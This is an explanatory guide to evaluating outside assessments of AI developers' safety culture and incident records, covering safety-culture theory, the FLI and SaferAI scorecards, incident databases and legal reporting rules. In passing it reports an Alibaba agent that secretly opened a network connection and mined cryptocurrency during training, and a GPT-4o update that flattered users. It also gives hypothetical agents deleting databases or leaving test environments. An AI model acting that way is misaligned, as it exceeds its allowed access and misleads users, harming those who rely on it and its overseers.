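# How to evaluate third-party assessments of AI developers' safety culture and incident records

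## What is safety culture, and who assesses it from outside?

Safety culture is the set of shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with other goals, such as speed or revenue. The idea comes from the nuclear industry, and researchers later applied it to aviation, manufacturing and offshore oil. Various outsiders now apply it to the companies that build advanced AI systems, sometimes without using the term. A third-party assessment is a judgement of a developer by someone outside it, regardless of how much access they had or who paid for the work. For example, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts grades nine developers. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the highest overall grade in the July 2026 edition was a C+, for Anthropic.

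### Where the term comes from

After the explosions at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, experts met under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to review the accident. The agency's advisory group on nuclear safety, INSAG, introduced the term "safety culture" in its summary report on that meeting. The term spread before people agreed on what it meant, and the group tried to settle its meaning in IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually known by its series number, INSAG-4. The report defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance" and do so "as an overriding priority". A 2016 IAEA wording, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), extends the definition from nuclear plants to protection and safety in general.

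This definition describes a good safety culture. In the neutral sense of the term, every organisation has a safety culture, though it may be a poor one. The word "overriding" means that the test comes when safety conflicts with other goals. INSAG expected safety policy to prevail over production and project schedules where necessary, and it opposed bonus schemes that reward output at the expense of safety. If an AI developer tests its models carefully while it is ahead of schedule, that is only weak evidence of a good safety culture.

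Because attitudes are intangible, INSAG proposed judging them by tangible signs, such as whether staff follow procedures even when a quicker method is available, and whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens. It expected every organisation to reply "But this is what we do already", and warned that good practices are not enough if people perform them mechanically. INSAG wrote its questions to help organisations examine themselves, which they could do by interviewing their own staff and opening their own records. Outsiders who assess an AI developer ask much the same questions, but they usually cannot interview its staff or open its records.

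### Three layers of culture

In *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010), the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein gave the standard account of why visible signs of culture mislead. He divided culture into three layers by how visible each is to an observer.

The surface level consists of artefacts, which are whatever a visitor can see or hear, such as organisation charts, routines and behaviour. At an AI developer, these would include test reports, release dates and the steps for approving a model. The next level consists of espoused values, which are what the organisation claims to believe. These include public pledges and the promises in a safety framework, the published policy in which a developer ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The deepest level consists of basic assumptions, which are beliefs so settled that members no longer argue about them. One such belief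 could be "A rival will build it anyway, so delay gains nothing."

Schein's earlier article in the MIT Sloan Management Review, *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, explains how assumptions form. When a group's way of coping with a problem works well enough to be considered valid, members teach it to newcomers as the correct way to think. It seems to follow that a group can learn as readily from lucky results as from skilled work. A developer that cuts its testing time on three releases and sees no resulting harm may conclude that short testing is enough.

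Outsiders mainly see artefacts and espoused values because those are what developers publish. Developers don't publish their underlying assumptions, and the staff who hold them may hardly notice them. According to Schein, artefacts are easy to observe but very difficult to decipher. The Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but the Egyptian ones were tombs and the Mayan ones were also temples. Similarly, a small safety team might mean neglect, or it might mean that every engineer does safety work. An observer who cannot tell which will tend to interpret it based on their own background, and Schein considered it "especially dangerous" to infer assumptions from artefacts alone.

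Schein suggested ways to study the deeper layer. An observer can live in the group for a long time or talk to insiders. *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes his advice to look for conflicts between what an organisation says and what it does, and then ask what drives its behaviour. His example is Hewlett-Packard, which preached teamwork and consensus while engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. The Future of Life Institute describes a similar conflict at Meta. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well on paper, but the institute judged that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract not to criticise the company) and by suppressing dissent in other ways. If that account is right, the mismatch is better evidence about Meta's culture than the policy text is.

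### Climate, incidents, near misses and violations

Safety climate is what staff say, usually in a survey, about how their workplace treats safety at a given time. *Safety Culture: A Concept in Chaos?* (Zhang, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2002) reviewed the competing definitions and found that most authors regard culture as enduring and resistant to change, and climate as a snapshot of it. Schein likewise classed climate as an artefact of culture. Suppose nine in ten employees of an AI developer say in a March survey that they can raise concerns freely. That result describes the climate. If a researcher asks in June for a two-week delay while a competitor prepares a launch, and her managers treat the request as disloyal without much thought, the habit behind their reaction is part of the culture.

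Assessors also need terms for different kinds of events. An incident is an event in which an AI system, or its development, caused harm or breached a safety limit. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A violation is a breach of a law, a public commitment or a developer's own safety rule.

A hypothetical example shows how incidents, near misses and violations differ. If a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks on its own, deletes a customer's live database, that is an incident. If the same agent proposes the same deletion at another firm and an engineer refuses permission, that is a near miss. If the developer promised to test the agent for destructive commands before release and skipped the tests, that is a violation, whether or not the agent ever deletes a database.

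Assessors can differ on what counts as an incident. An agent that leaves its test environment and damages nothing has breached a safety limit, so the definition above counts the event as an incident, but an assessor who records only harm would omit it. Near misses are even harder for outsiders to count, because they hear of one only if someone inside reports it and someone else passes the report on. The record therefore depends heavily on reporting culture, the part of safety culture that determines whether people report errors and concerns and whether anyone acts on them. Even physical injuries can go unreported. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites a US government audit which suggested that employees leave up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus.

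### Six kinds of assessor

Outside assessors of AI developers do quite different jobs. The table shows the usual pattern for each kind of assessor, though individual organisations depart from it and some do several of these jobs at once.

| Kind of assessor | What it sees | Who usually pays | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard publisher | Public documents, test results, developers' answers to questionnaires | Donors to a non-profit | Grades or rankings of several developers on common indicators |
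| Incident database | News reports, public submissions, developers' disclosures | Donors, universities or public bodies | Searchable records of events |
| Watchdog that tracks commitments | Public promises, later versions of them, visible conduct | Donors | Lists of promises kept, changed or broken |
| Incident investigator | Evidence about one event, sometimes with internal logs and interviews | The developer, a public body or the investigator's own funders | An account of causes, often with recommendations |
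| Auditor with inside access | Non-public records, systems and staff, within agreed limits | Often the developer under audit | An opinion against stated criteria, published in full, in part or not at all |
| Regulator or legislator | Whatever the law allows it to demand, plus testimony | Taxpayers, sometimes through fees on industry | Orders, fines, hearings, official reports |

Most third-party assessments fall in the upper rows of the table. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Outsiders with only this access often cannot tell under what conditions a developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. But a developer that grants inside access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

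The industry also uses the phrase "third-party assessment" more narrowly. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, covers outside experts whom a developer engages to check, challenge or supplement its tests of a model and its safeguards. It expressly excludes broader auditing. Such an expert may establish that a model resists a certain kind of misuse but learn almost nothing about how the company behaves when safety conflicts with a launch date. A developer can therefore truthfully claim a good third-party assessment even if no one has examined its culture.

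### From evidence to a forecast

Assessors reason in the same way whatever their access. They infer a developer's practices from the evidence and its culture from those practices, then use the culture to forecast future safety. Readers usually care most about the forecast, which often concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

A developer's published policy may require a safety review before every release, but the step from evidence to practice fails if staff skip the review when a deadline is close. Even if they always hold it, the step from practice to culture fails when reviewers have learned never to refuse a release, which is the mechanical compliance that INSAG warned about. And even if the reviewers are independent and conscientious, the step from culture to future safety can fail because the next model may go wrong in a way that no one thought to test for.

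Safety researchers have studied the last step most closely, and a small Dutch case shows how badly it can go wrong. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker surveyed a helicopter squadron of the Royal Netherlands Air Force in September 2013 and discussed the results in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (2022). For each of 28 items, respondents chose which of five descriptions best fitted their squadron. Each description matched a level on a ladder of maturity, from "pathological" to "generative", and the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that the best answer was not obvious. Thirty-one of the 76 members replied, and they described a fairly mature culture.

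In October one of the squadron's helicopters struck a light post with its rotor while taxiing. The co-pilot had noticed a light post and decided not to mention it to the crew. A similar collision had happened three years before. The researchers matched the official investigation's findings to the same maturity ladder, and the findings indicated a less mature culture than the crews had described on openness, learning lessons and the balance between safety and the mission. The findings indicated a more mature culture than the crews had described on empowerment, because the crew had rejected a parking spot they thought unsafe and carried on without the ground marshaller. This seemed to show a mature willingness to use their own judgement, but it was also among the causes of the accident.

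The study's title claims too much, because one accident in one squadron cannot establish that high scores predict bad outcomes. The researchers assigned findings to rungs by "best fit", using an investigation written by people who already knew that the helicopter had crashed. The study also cannot show whether a good culture failed to protect the squadron or the crews overrated their culture. But the assessment would have falsely reassured anyone who relied on it. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues cite an earlier study by Stian Antonsen, which found a similar mismatch between a survey and the investigation of a major oil and gas incident.

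Beus and colleagues had much more data because they ran a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. They separated studies that measured safety climate before injuries from studies that measured it afterwards. Injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than climate predicted injuries, presumably because people who have seen colleagues hurt think worse of their employer's precautions. The link between climate and later injuries also weakened as the study period lengthened. The question remains unsettled, because an earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found that climate was the better predictor, though it did not separate individual perceptions from those of whole groups. If Beus and colleagues are right, staff complaints that follow a well-known AI incident are partly caused by it, and an assessor who treats the incident and the complaints as independent evidence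 counts some of that evidence twice.

### Should anyone try to measure culture?

A sceptic could conclude that assessors should give up on culture and judge only specific practices, such as whether the developer ran the promised test or whether an employee can report a problem to the board. A developer can at least refute a claim about a specific practice. Researchers' disagreement about how to define and measure safety culture also gives this view some support. Among the articles that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, 18 defined safety culture, but only seven of those definitions broadly agreed, and 12 defined safety climate, no two in exactly the same way. Beus and colleagues found that climate questionnaires measured between one and twelve factors. Some included the inherent danger of the job, which doesn't reflect the employer's attitude, and such unrelated content inflated the apparent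 link between climate and injuries.

Defenders of measurement reply that safety culture can be measured, though imprecisely. Casey, Griffin and colleagues note in *Safety climate and culture* that several meta-analyses have linked safety climate to safety outcomes. This answers the claim that there is nothing to measure, but it does not settle the question for AI, because the evidence comes largely from workplaces where injuries are common enough to count. A company can be good at preventing those injuries and still be bad at preventing disasters. The usual example is the Texas City oil refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005.

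One reason to assess culture as well as practices is that practices change. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they approach certain danger limits. An assessor who looked only at practices could have recorded those pledges accurately without forming a view on whether they would last. To predict what a developer will do with its next model, an assessor needs some opinion about what lies behind its current rules, which is an opinion about its culture.

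A claim about safety culture should name the practices it rests on, and some practices are better evidence than others. Of the dimensions of safety climate that Beus and colleagues compared, employees' perception of management's commitment to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is probably what managers did when safety would have meant giving up a launch or a customer, which outsiders rarely get to see.

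## How do scorecards turn public evidence into grades?

The Future of Life Institute's panel grades companies on a wide range of practices, while SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, scores only the text of companies' safety frameworks. Both publish much of the material behind their scores, so readers can redo some of the arithmetic and see which scoring choices affect the grades.

### From evidence to a letter

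The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, published in July, is the fourth since 2024. The institute chose nine companies, mainly by their standing on a public leaderboard of AI models, and required at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It assessed them on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

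Each indicator is a topic on which the institute's staff gather facts. Under "bug bounties", for example, they record whether a company pays outsiders who find safety flaws in its models. Staff searched company documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a survey of 35 questions (34, according to the survey's introduction), and five of the nine companies answered.

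The staff arranged this evidence into grading sheets for seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Reviewers graded the domains that matched their expertise and gave each company one letter per domain. They used a short verbal scale. In governance, for instance, a B means defined roles with minor gaps in enforcement or transparency, and a D means vague roles and few channels for reporting problems. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decided how to weigh them. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

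| Company | Overall score | Grade | Answered the 2026 survey | Whistleblowing policy (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | 5.6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No | 0.5 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | 0.0 |
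| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | 0.5 |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. On the institute's scale, an A is worth 4.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a D- 0.7 and an F 0. The published grades fit a rule of rounding down. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- than to a C+, but Anthropic got a C+. If the institute had rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI would have a C+, and only Mistral would have failed. One of the report's key findings, "Three companies receive failing grades", therefore depends on rounding down. The institute also applies the rule inconsistently, because its tables give OpenAI a C while a passage of its text gives the same score a C+.

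Averaging also hides disagreement. Two Bs and two Ds average to a C, as do four Cs, but a reader should be less confident in the first result. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell which case applies.

There is a reasonable argument for letting reviewers choose their own weights. The current-harms domain has nine indicators, and an expert may well think that mass production of sexual images of children deserves more than a ninth of the grade. But a company's grade in this domain then depends partly on what catches a reviewer's attention, and reviewers may count a fact against one company and overlook it at another. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved away from earlier bans on military use of their systems, but that reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. A press report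 linking Anthropic's model to a strike on a school in Iran may partly explain the difference, since there was no equivalent for the other companies.

### How far can culture move the score?

The institute concedes that its method "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". The index's most direct measure of culture is an indicator on reporting culture, one of four indicators in the governance domain, which is one of six domains.

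A company whose reporting culture grade falls from an A to an F loses four points on that indicator. If all the indicators in a domain count equally, its governance score falls by 4/4, or one point, and its overall score falls by 4/24, or about 0.17. OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27, so it would still have ranked second if reviewers had lowered its reporting culture grade from an A to an F. Only two of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking are smaller than 0.17: those between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and between DeepSeek and Mistral.

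Equal weights are an assumption, since the institute let its reviewers choose the weights. The same fall would lower a company's overall score by somewhere between zero, if every reviewer ignored reporting culture, and 4/6, or 0.67, if every reviewer treated it as the whole of governance. The upper figure is larger than any gap in the ranking except the one between Google DeepMind and Meta.

Culture also affects the score in other ways. One of the safety-framework indicators covers "safety-oriented culture" among several other things, and a company with a good culture will presumably test its models more carefully. But a developer could keep its place in the ranking even if an investigator found strong evidence that it punishes staff for raising concerns.

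Letter grades change more easily than ranks. Anthropic is 0.04 short of a B-. With equal weights, an improvement of one full letter on a single governance indicator would add 0.04 and bring it to the boundary, so a reported rise from a C+ to a B- could reflect one revised policy.

### How missing information becomes a grade

Scorecard publishers have to decide how to grade a company when they find no information. The Future of Life Institute addresses this most explicitly in its table on whistleblowing policies, which tell employees how to report wrongdoing and how the company will protect them. The table breaks policy quality into 29 items, each scored from 0 to 10, and the institute's staff gave a zero to any item they found no information about. Most items come from international standards, such as the European Union's whistleblowing directive. Some are specific to AI, such as protection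 for employees who report a breach of the company's safety framework.

A zero can therefore mean that a company has no such rule, or that it has one and hasn't made it public. DeepSeek and Z.ai score 0.0 overall. Every company scores zero on having a secure system for documenting complaints, though it's hard to believe that a company as large as Google has none. The zero is a fair measure of what outsiders can confirm, but only a guess at how well the company protects its staff.

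Survey answers can change a company's score considerably. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, only a public code of conduct that covers some of the same ground, and it scores 2 out of 10 for making its policy accessible. Its overall score is still 5.6, slightly above that of OpenAI, which publishes its policy in full. The difference comes from survey answers that Google gave the institute privately and the institute then published. In the 2026 survey, Google ticked "No changes since last year", which skipped the whistleblowing questions, so its score appears to rest on answers from an earlier edition. Z.ai ticked the same box and scored 0.0, presumably because it had given no earlier answers.

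The institute also weights the items unequally, which is easy to miss in the table. It groups the 29 items into five dimensions and averages the dimensions, so an item in a small dimension counts for more than an item in a large one. There are eight items on reporting channels and four on AI-specific rules, so each AI-specific item carries twice the weight of a reporting-channel item. This calculation reproduces the published averages for Anthropic and OpenAI, but not for Google. All four of Google's AI-specific items are scored 10, yet the table gives their average as 9. If the item scores are right, Google's overall average should be about 5.8, the highest of the nine companies, even though Google has no public policy.

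The survey also affects the grades more generally. The five companies that answered it take the top five places. Perhaps careful companies are more willing to answer questions, but answering also raises the score directly, because taking part in the survey is one of the ten indicators of information sharing. With equal weights, the difference between an A and an F on that indicator changes the overall score by 4/60, or about 0.07. Z.ai finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, so it may have placed fifth only because it answered the survey. xAI dropped from fourth to seventh, and this was the first time since the first edition that it did not return the survey.

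A lack of public information does not always count against a company. Reviewers looked for cases of retaliation against whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral and found none. Some concluded that there was not much to evaluate, while others noted the clean record. A secretive company thus gets zeros for its whistleblowing policy but may get some credit for the absence of scandals, even though both results occur because hardly any information about it becomes public.

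### The incident sheet

The Summer 2026 edition added an indicator called "Major Safety Incidents & Response". It covers publicly reported incidents involving a company's AI products that caused or could have caused serious harm, along with the company's response. This is broader than the previous section's definition of an incident because it includes some near misses. The institute's staff went beyond even this scope, listing very different kinds of events on the same sheet.

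| Kind of event | Example from the sheet | What it might tell a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse that the company detected | Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool against roughly thirty targets | Safeguards failed at first, but monitoring worked |
| Unproven claim in a lawsuit | Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT contributed to their 16-year-old son's suicide | Little until a court or an investigator tests the evidence |
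| Harm linked to another company's product | Families sued Google over chatbots made by Character.AI, calling Google a co-creator | More about Google's business ties than about its own models |
| Harm from the company's own product | Researchers estimated that xAI's Grok made about three million sexualised images in under two weeks | Safeguards were weak at release |
| Attack on the company | Hackers stole 450 code repositories from Mistral | How well the company protects its own systems |
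| Misbehaviour during training | An Alibaba agent opened a hidden network connection and used company chips to mine cryptocurrency | How the model behaves, and whether the company publishes bad news |

The sheet has no scores and no rule for comparing these events, so the reviewers had to make the comparisons themselves. Their comments suggest they made some sensible distinctions. They credited Alibaba, whose researchers described the mining incident in a paper, with having "properly addressed it". They gave xAI an F for current harms. After xAI announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, journalists found that users could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them publicly.

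Other comments are harder to defend. One reviewer cited a New Mexico jury's $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. Meta had asked the court to bar any mention of AI chatbots from the trial. The verdict may be good evidence about how Meta treats risks to children, but it is not clearly evidence about an AI product. Reviewers also criticized Google DeepMind over the Character.AI lawsuits. Google says Character.AI designed and managed its own models. The parties settled, so no court decided how much responsibility Google bore.

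The sheet also contains mistakes. It dates an attack on DeepSeek to January 2026 but cites a news report from January 2025. Under Alibaba it lists survey answers about emergency drills and a round-the-clock duty roster, though Alibaba returned no survey. The answers probably belong to Z.ai, which the institute praises elsewhere for its incident-response arrangements. All seven reviewers worked from the same sheets, so having several reviewers may not protect the grades from errors by the staff who compiled them.

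A larger problem, which the institute acknowledges, is that it cannot check companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". The incident sheet at least draws on courts, journalists and outside researchers, and four of the other current-harms indicators are benchmark results, which do not depend on how a company describes itself. The institute relies much more on what companies have written in domains such as safety frameworks and governance.

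### SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks

In SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks and deliberately ignored everything else the companies had published. An earlier SaferAI assessment had included research papers and model cards, which describe a model's abilities and test results. The researchers dropped these because large companies publish more, and because a paper may describe a single experiment, whereas a framework states what the company will keep doing.

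The researchers used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, each with a checklist. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Scores can be 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and a company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will". The criteria are grouped into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Within each dimension, the researchers weighted the criteria by their own judgement of importance.

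| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | xAI | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 22% | 14% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 21% | 11% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 5% | 14% |
| Governing the process | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 12% | 16% | 23% |
| Overall score | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 16% | 16% |

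Microsoft and Amazon both scored 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. These low percentages are measured against an ideal that the researchers call aspirational. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. This comparison is more useful than the raw score because it shows what companies have already been willing to promise. Anthropic's scores predate the new version of its framework, released in February 2026.

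Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI depends on how the four dimensions are weighted. OpenAI scores higher on identification and analysis, and Anthropic scores higher on treatment and governance. With equal weights, identification and analysis together make up 50% of the score. If their share rose to about 57%, the two companies would tie, and beyond that OpenAI would lead. Nobody has shown that the right share is 50% rather than 60%, so the order of the top two means very little. The finding that both are well ahead of Cohere is much more reliable, since each beats it in all four dimensions.

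Stelling and colleagues explain their reasoning more openly than the institute. They give a quotation and an explanation for each of their 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can dispute a particular sentence. But the same team chose the criteria, set the weights and awarded the scores, whereas the institute separated the people who gathered evidence from the people who graded it. SaferAI also helped write the framework that came third, which belongs to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The researchers disclose this, but it is still a conflict of interest, because a framework drafted with SaferAI's help is likely to cover what SaferAI looks for, even if the scoring was fair.

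The scores on culture show the limits of the method. On whether a company builds awareness of risk into everyday work, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, because its framework describes "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of its engineers, interviews with engineering teams about early signs of risk, and regular safety drills. The researchers did not check whether NVIDIA holds the drills, or what happens when an engineer reports a problem during one, so the score measures what Schein calls an espoused value.

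xAI is an even clearer case. It scored 75% for committing to tell the public about risks, although Stelling and colleagues themselves note that it released its Grok 4 model without a model card after promising to share evaluation results. They aren't contradicting themselves, because they set out to score the promise. But a reader who took 75% as a description of xAI's behaviour would be badly wrong.

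The choice of documents can reverse which company scores higher. SaferAI gave xAI 75% and OpenAI 25% on whether staff can speak up, because xAI's framework promises to protect whistleblowers and OpenAI's does not promise to refrain from retaliation. The Future of Life Institute also looked at separate whistleblowing policies, found that OpenAI explicitly banned retaliation, and scored OpenAI 5.4 out of 10 and xAI 1.0. Someone who quoted only one of these results could make either company look better at protecting staff who raise concerns.

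The two scorecards also treat missing frameworks differently. SaferAI scored only companies that had published one. Cohere published one and came last, while Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had promised to publish frameworks but hadn't, so they have no score. The institute gave Mistral an F for its missing framework and Z.ai a D-, with some credit for signing voluntary commitments and having a safety team. The institute's approach seems better here, because a company should not be able to avoid a bad score by breaking its promise to publish.

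Agreement between the two scorecards does not amount to two independent judgements, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for the safety-frameworks domain, though the institute's own panel awarded the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI lead in both, which shows that two groups read much the same evidence in a similar way.

### Are scores for documents worth having?

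The best argument for scorecards is that they are usually better than leaving people to compare companies' frameworks themselves. The twelve frameworks run to more than 100 pages and follow no common outline, so few customers, journalists or legislators will do it. A scorecard publisher asks every company the same questions and repeats them later. The institute kept 35 of its indicators from the previous edition, so readers can see whether a particular practice has changed. Stelling and colleagues add that when one company makes a commitment, others find it harder to claim that the commitment is impractical.

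Scorecards may also push companies to disclose more. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. The evidence from the institute's survey is mixed. Meta used it to describe a whistleblowing policy that it doesn't publish in full, and to announce that it was developing new procedures for reporting AI risks. But xAI stopped answering, and three other companies sent nothing. Candour can also backfire. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its external safety tests related to internal use of its model, and it revealed that testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The institute recommended that OpenAI change the practice, but didn't criticise competitors that may do the same without saying so.

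Critics object that scorecards reward companies for producing documents. The Future of Life Institute recommends ways for each company to "improve their future scores with relatively modest effort". Some would take a lot of effort, such as building a substantial safety team at xAI, but others, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, might take a competent lawyer a week. If publishing a policy earns as much credit as years of careful habits, companies will publish the policy first, and their scores will improve faster than their safety.

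Defenders can answer that written promises carry legal risk. Stelling and colleagues argue that detailed commitments expose a company to liability and that this exposure is the purpose of a framework. Under California's SB 53, which regulates the largest AI developers, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

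This answer works well for precise promises but poorly for vague ones. G42 promises annual external audits of its compliance with its framework, so a year later anyone can ask who did the audit. NVIDIA's promise to embed "risk-aware practices" also earned a high mark, but proving that NVIDIA had broken it would be very difficult.

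## Where do AI incident records come from, and what do they leave out?

Most public records of AI incidents start with a news story. Someone who looks up a developer's incident record, meaning all known incidents involving the developer, from any source, will mostly find events that a journalist heard about and thought worth reporting. Developers' own reports, court filings and reports to governments add to this, but they are only partly public.

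### Three public databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in 2020 and relies on articles that anyone can submit. Human editors decide whether each article describes "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involved an AI system. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, though some actively search for incidents. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the human editing produces better records, but coverage leans towards English-language media and high-profile events.

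AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also reviews submissions from anyone, but accepts a wider range of events. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) point to an entry about scientific journals that published papers with AI-written introductions. This does not meet the definition of an incident used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with its own list of incidents, though it may be a scandal.

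The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is largely automated. Software collects clusters of news articles about the same event, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. This makes AIM much larger than the AIID. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AIID held 1,460 incidents. But the software processes only four days of news at a time, so AIM may list an event again if a newspaper covers it again a month later.

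Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM and the AIID for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. AIM had 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and stories about general trends. The AIID had 12 matching entries: six individual cases, three safety tests and three accounts of a wider problem. The researchers estimated that those 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all of them from two of the wider accounts. The number of entries therefore doesn't show how many people were harmed, because an entry can represent one person, thousands of people or nobody.

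An incident can also appear in one database and be missing from another. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compiled 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. The researchers removed duplicates, so the AIID may hold somewhat more than 47 of them, but an assessor who searched only the AIID would probably have missed most.

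### What developers and courts add

By late 2025, the Future of Life Institute had found published reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind about people misusing their models. The reports describe, for example, influence campaigns and attempts to write malware, and some give the number of accounts the company banned. Outsiders would have little other way to learn about most of these cases. But each company chooses which cases to publish, and the reports mainly cover what attackers did rather than the company's own mistakes. The institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the three companies, or at Meta or xAI.

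Developers sometimes describe their own failures. OpenAI explained why it withdrew an update that made its GPT-4o model too flattering, and Alibaba's researchers disclosed the agent that mined cryptocurrency during training. Companies respond much less often to incident reports filed by others. In 2023, the AIID's editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system into use). *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that only 5.8% of new incidents since then had one.

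A lawsuit can reveal an event long after it happened, and the complaint may include chat logs that the company would never have published. But the complaint is one side's account, and it exists only if somebody suffered harm, realised that an AI system was involved and found a lawyer. If the parties settle, as they did in the Character.AI cases, the court may never establish what happened. Near misses rarely lead to lawsuits, because nobody has a loss to claim for.

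### Reports that the law requires

By December 2026, the European Union and California legally required developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but New York did not yet.

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

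Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the EU's Code of Practice or by other means. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Commitment 9 of the Code, a company must first report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. It must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the two-day limit applies to disruption of critical infrastructure, and a report should include any related pattern of near misses. Companies must also monitor the press and public incident databases for serious incidents, so some of these official reports may originate in news stories.

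artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2025 as the date when the EU rules took effect and 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin to enforce them. Nothing in them requires the authorities to publish the reports.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Mengesha and colleagues describe its reporting triggers as catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events. The threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The law's text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such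 as the police, within 24 hours.

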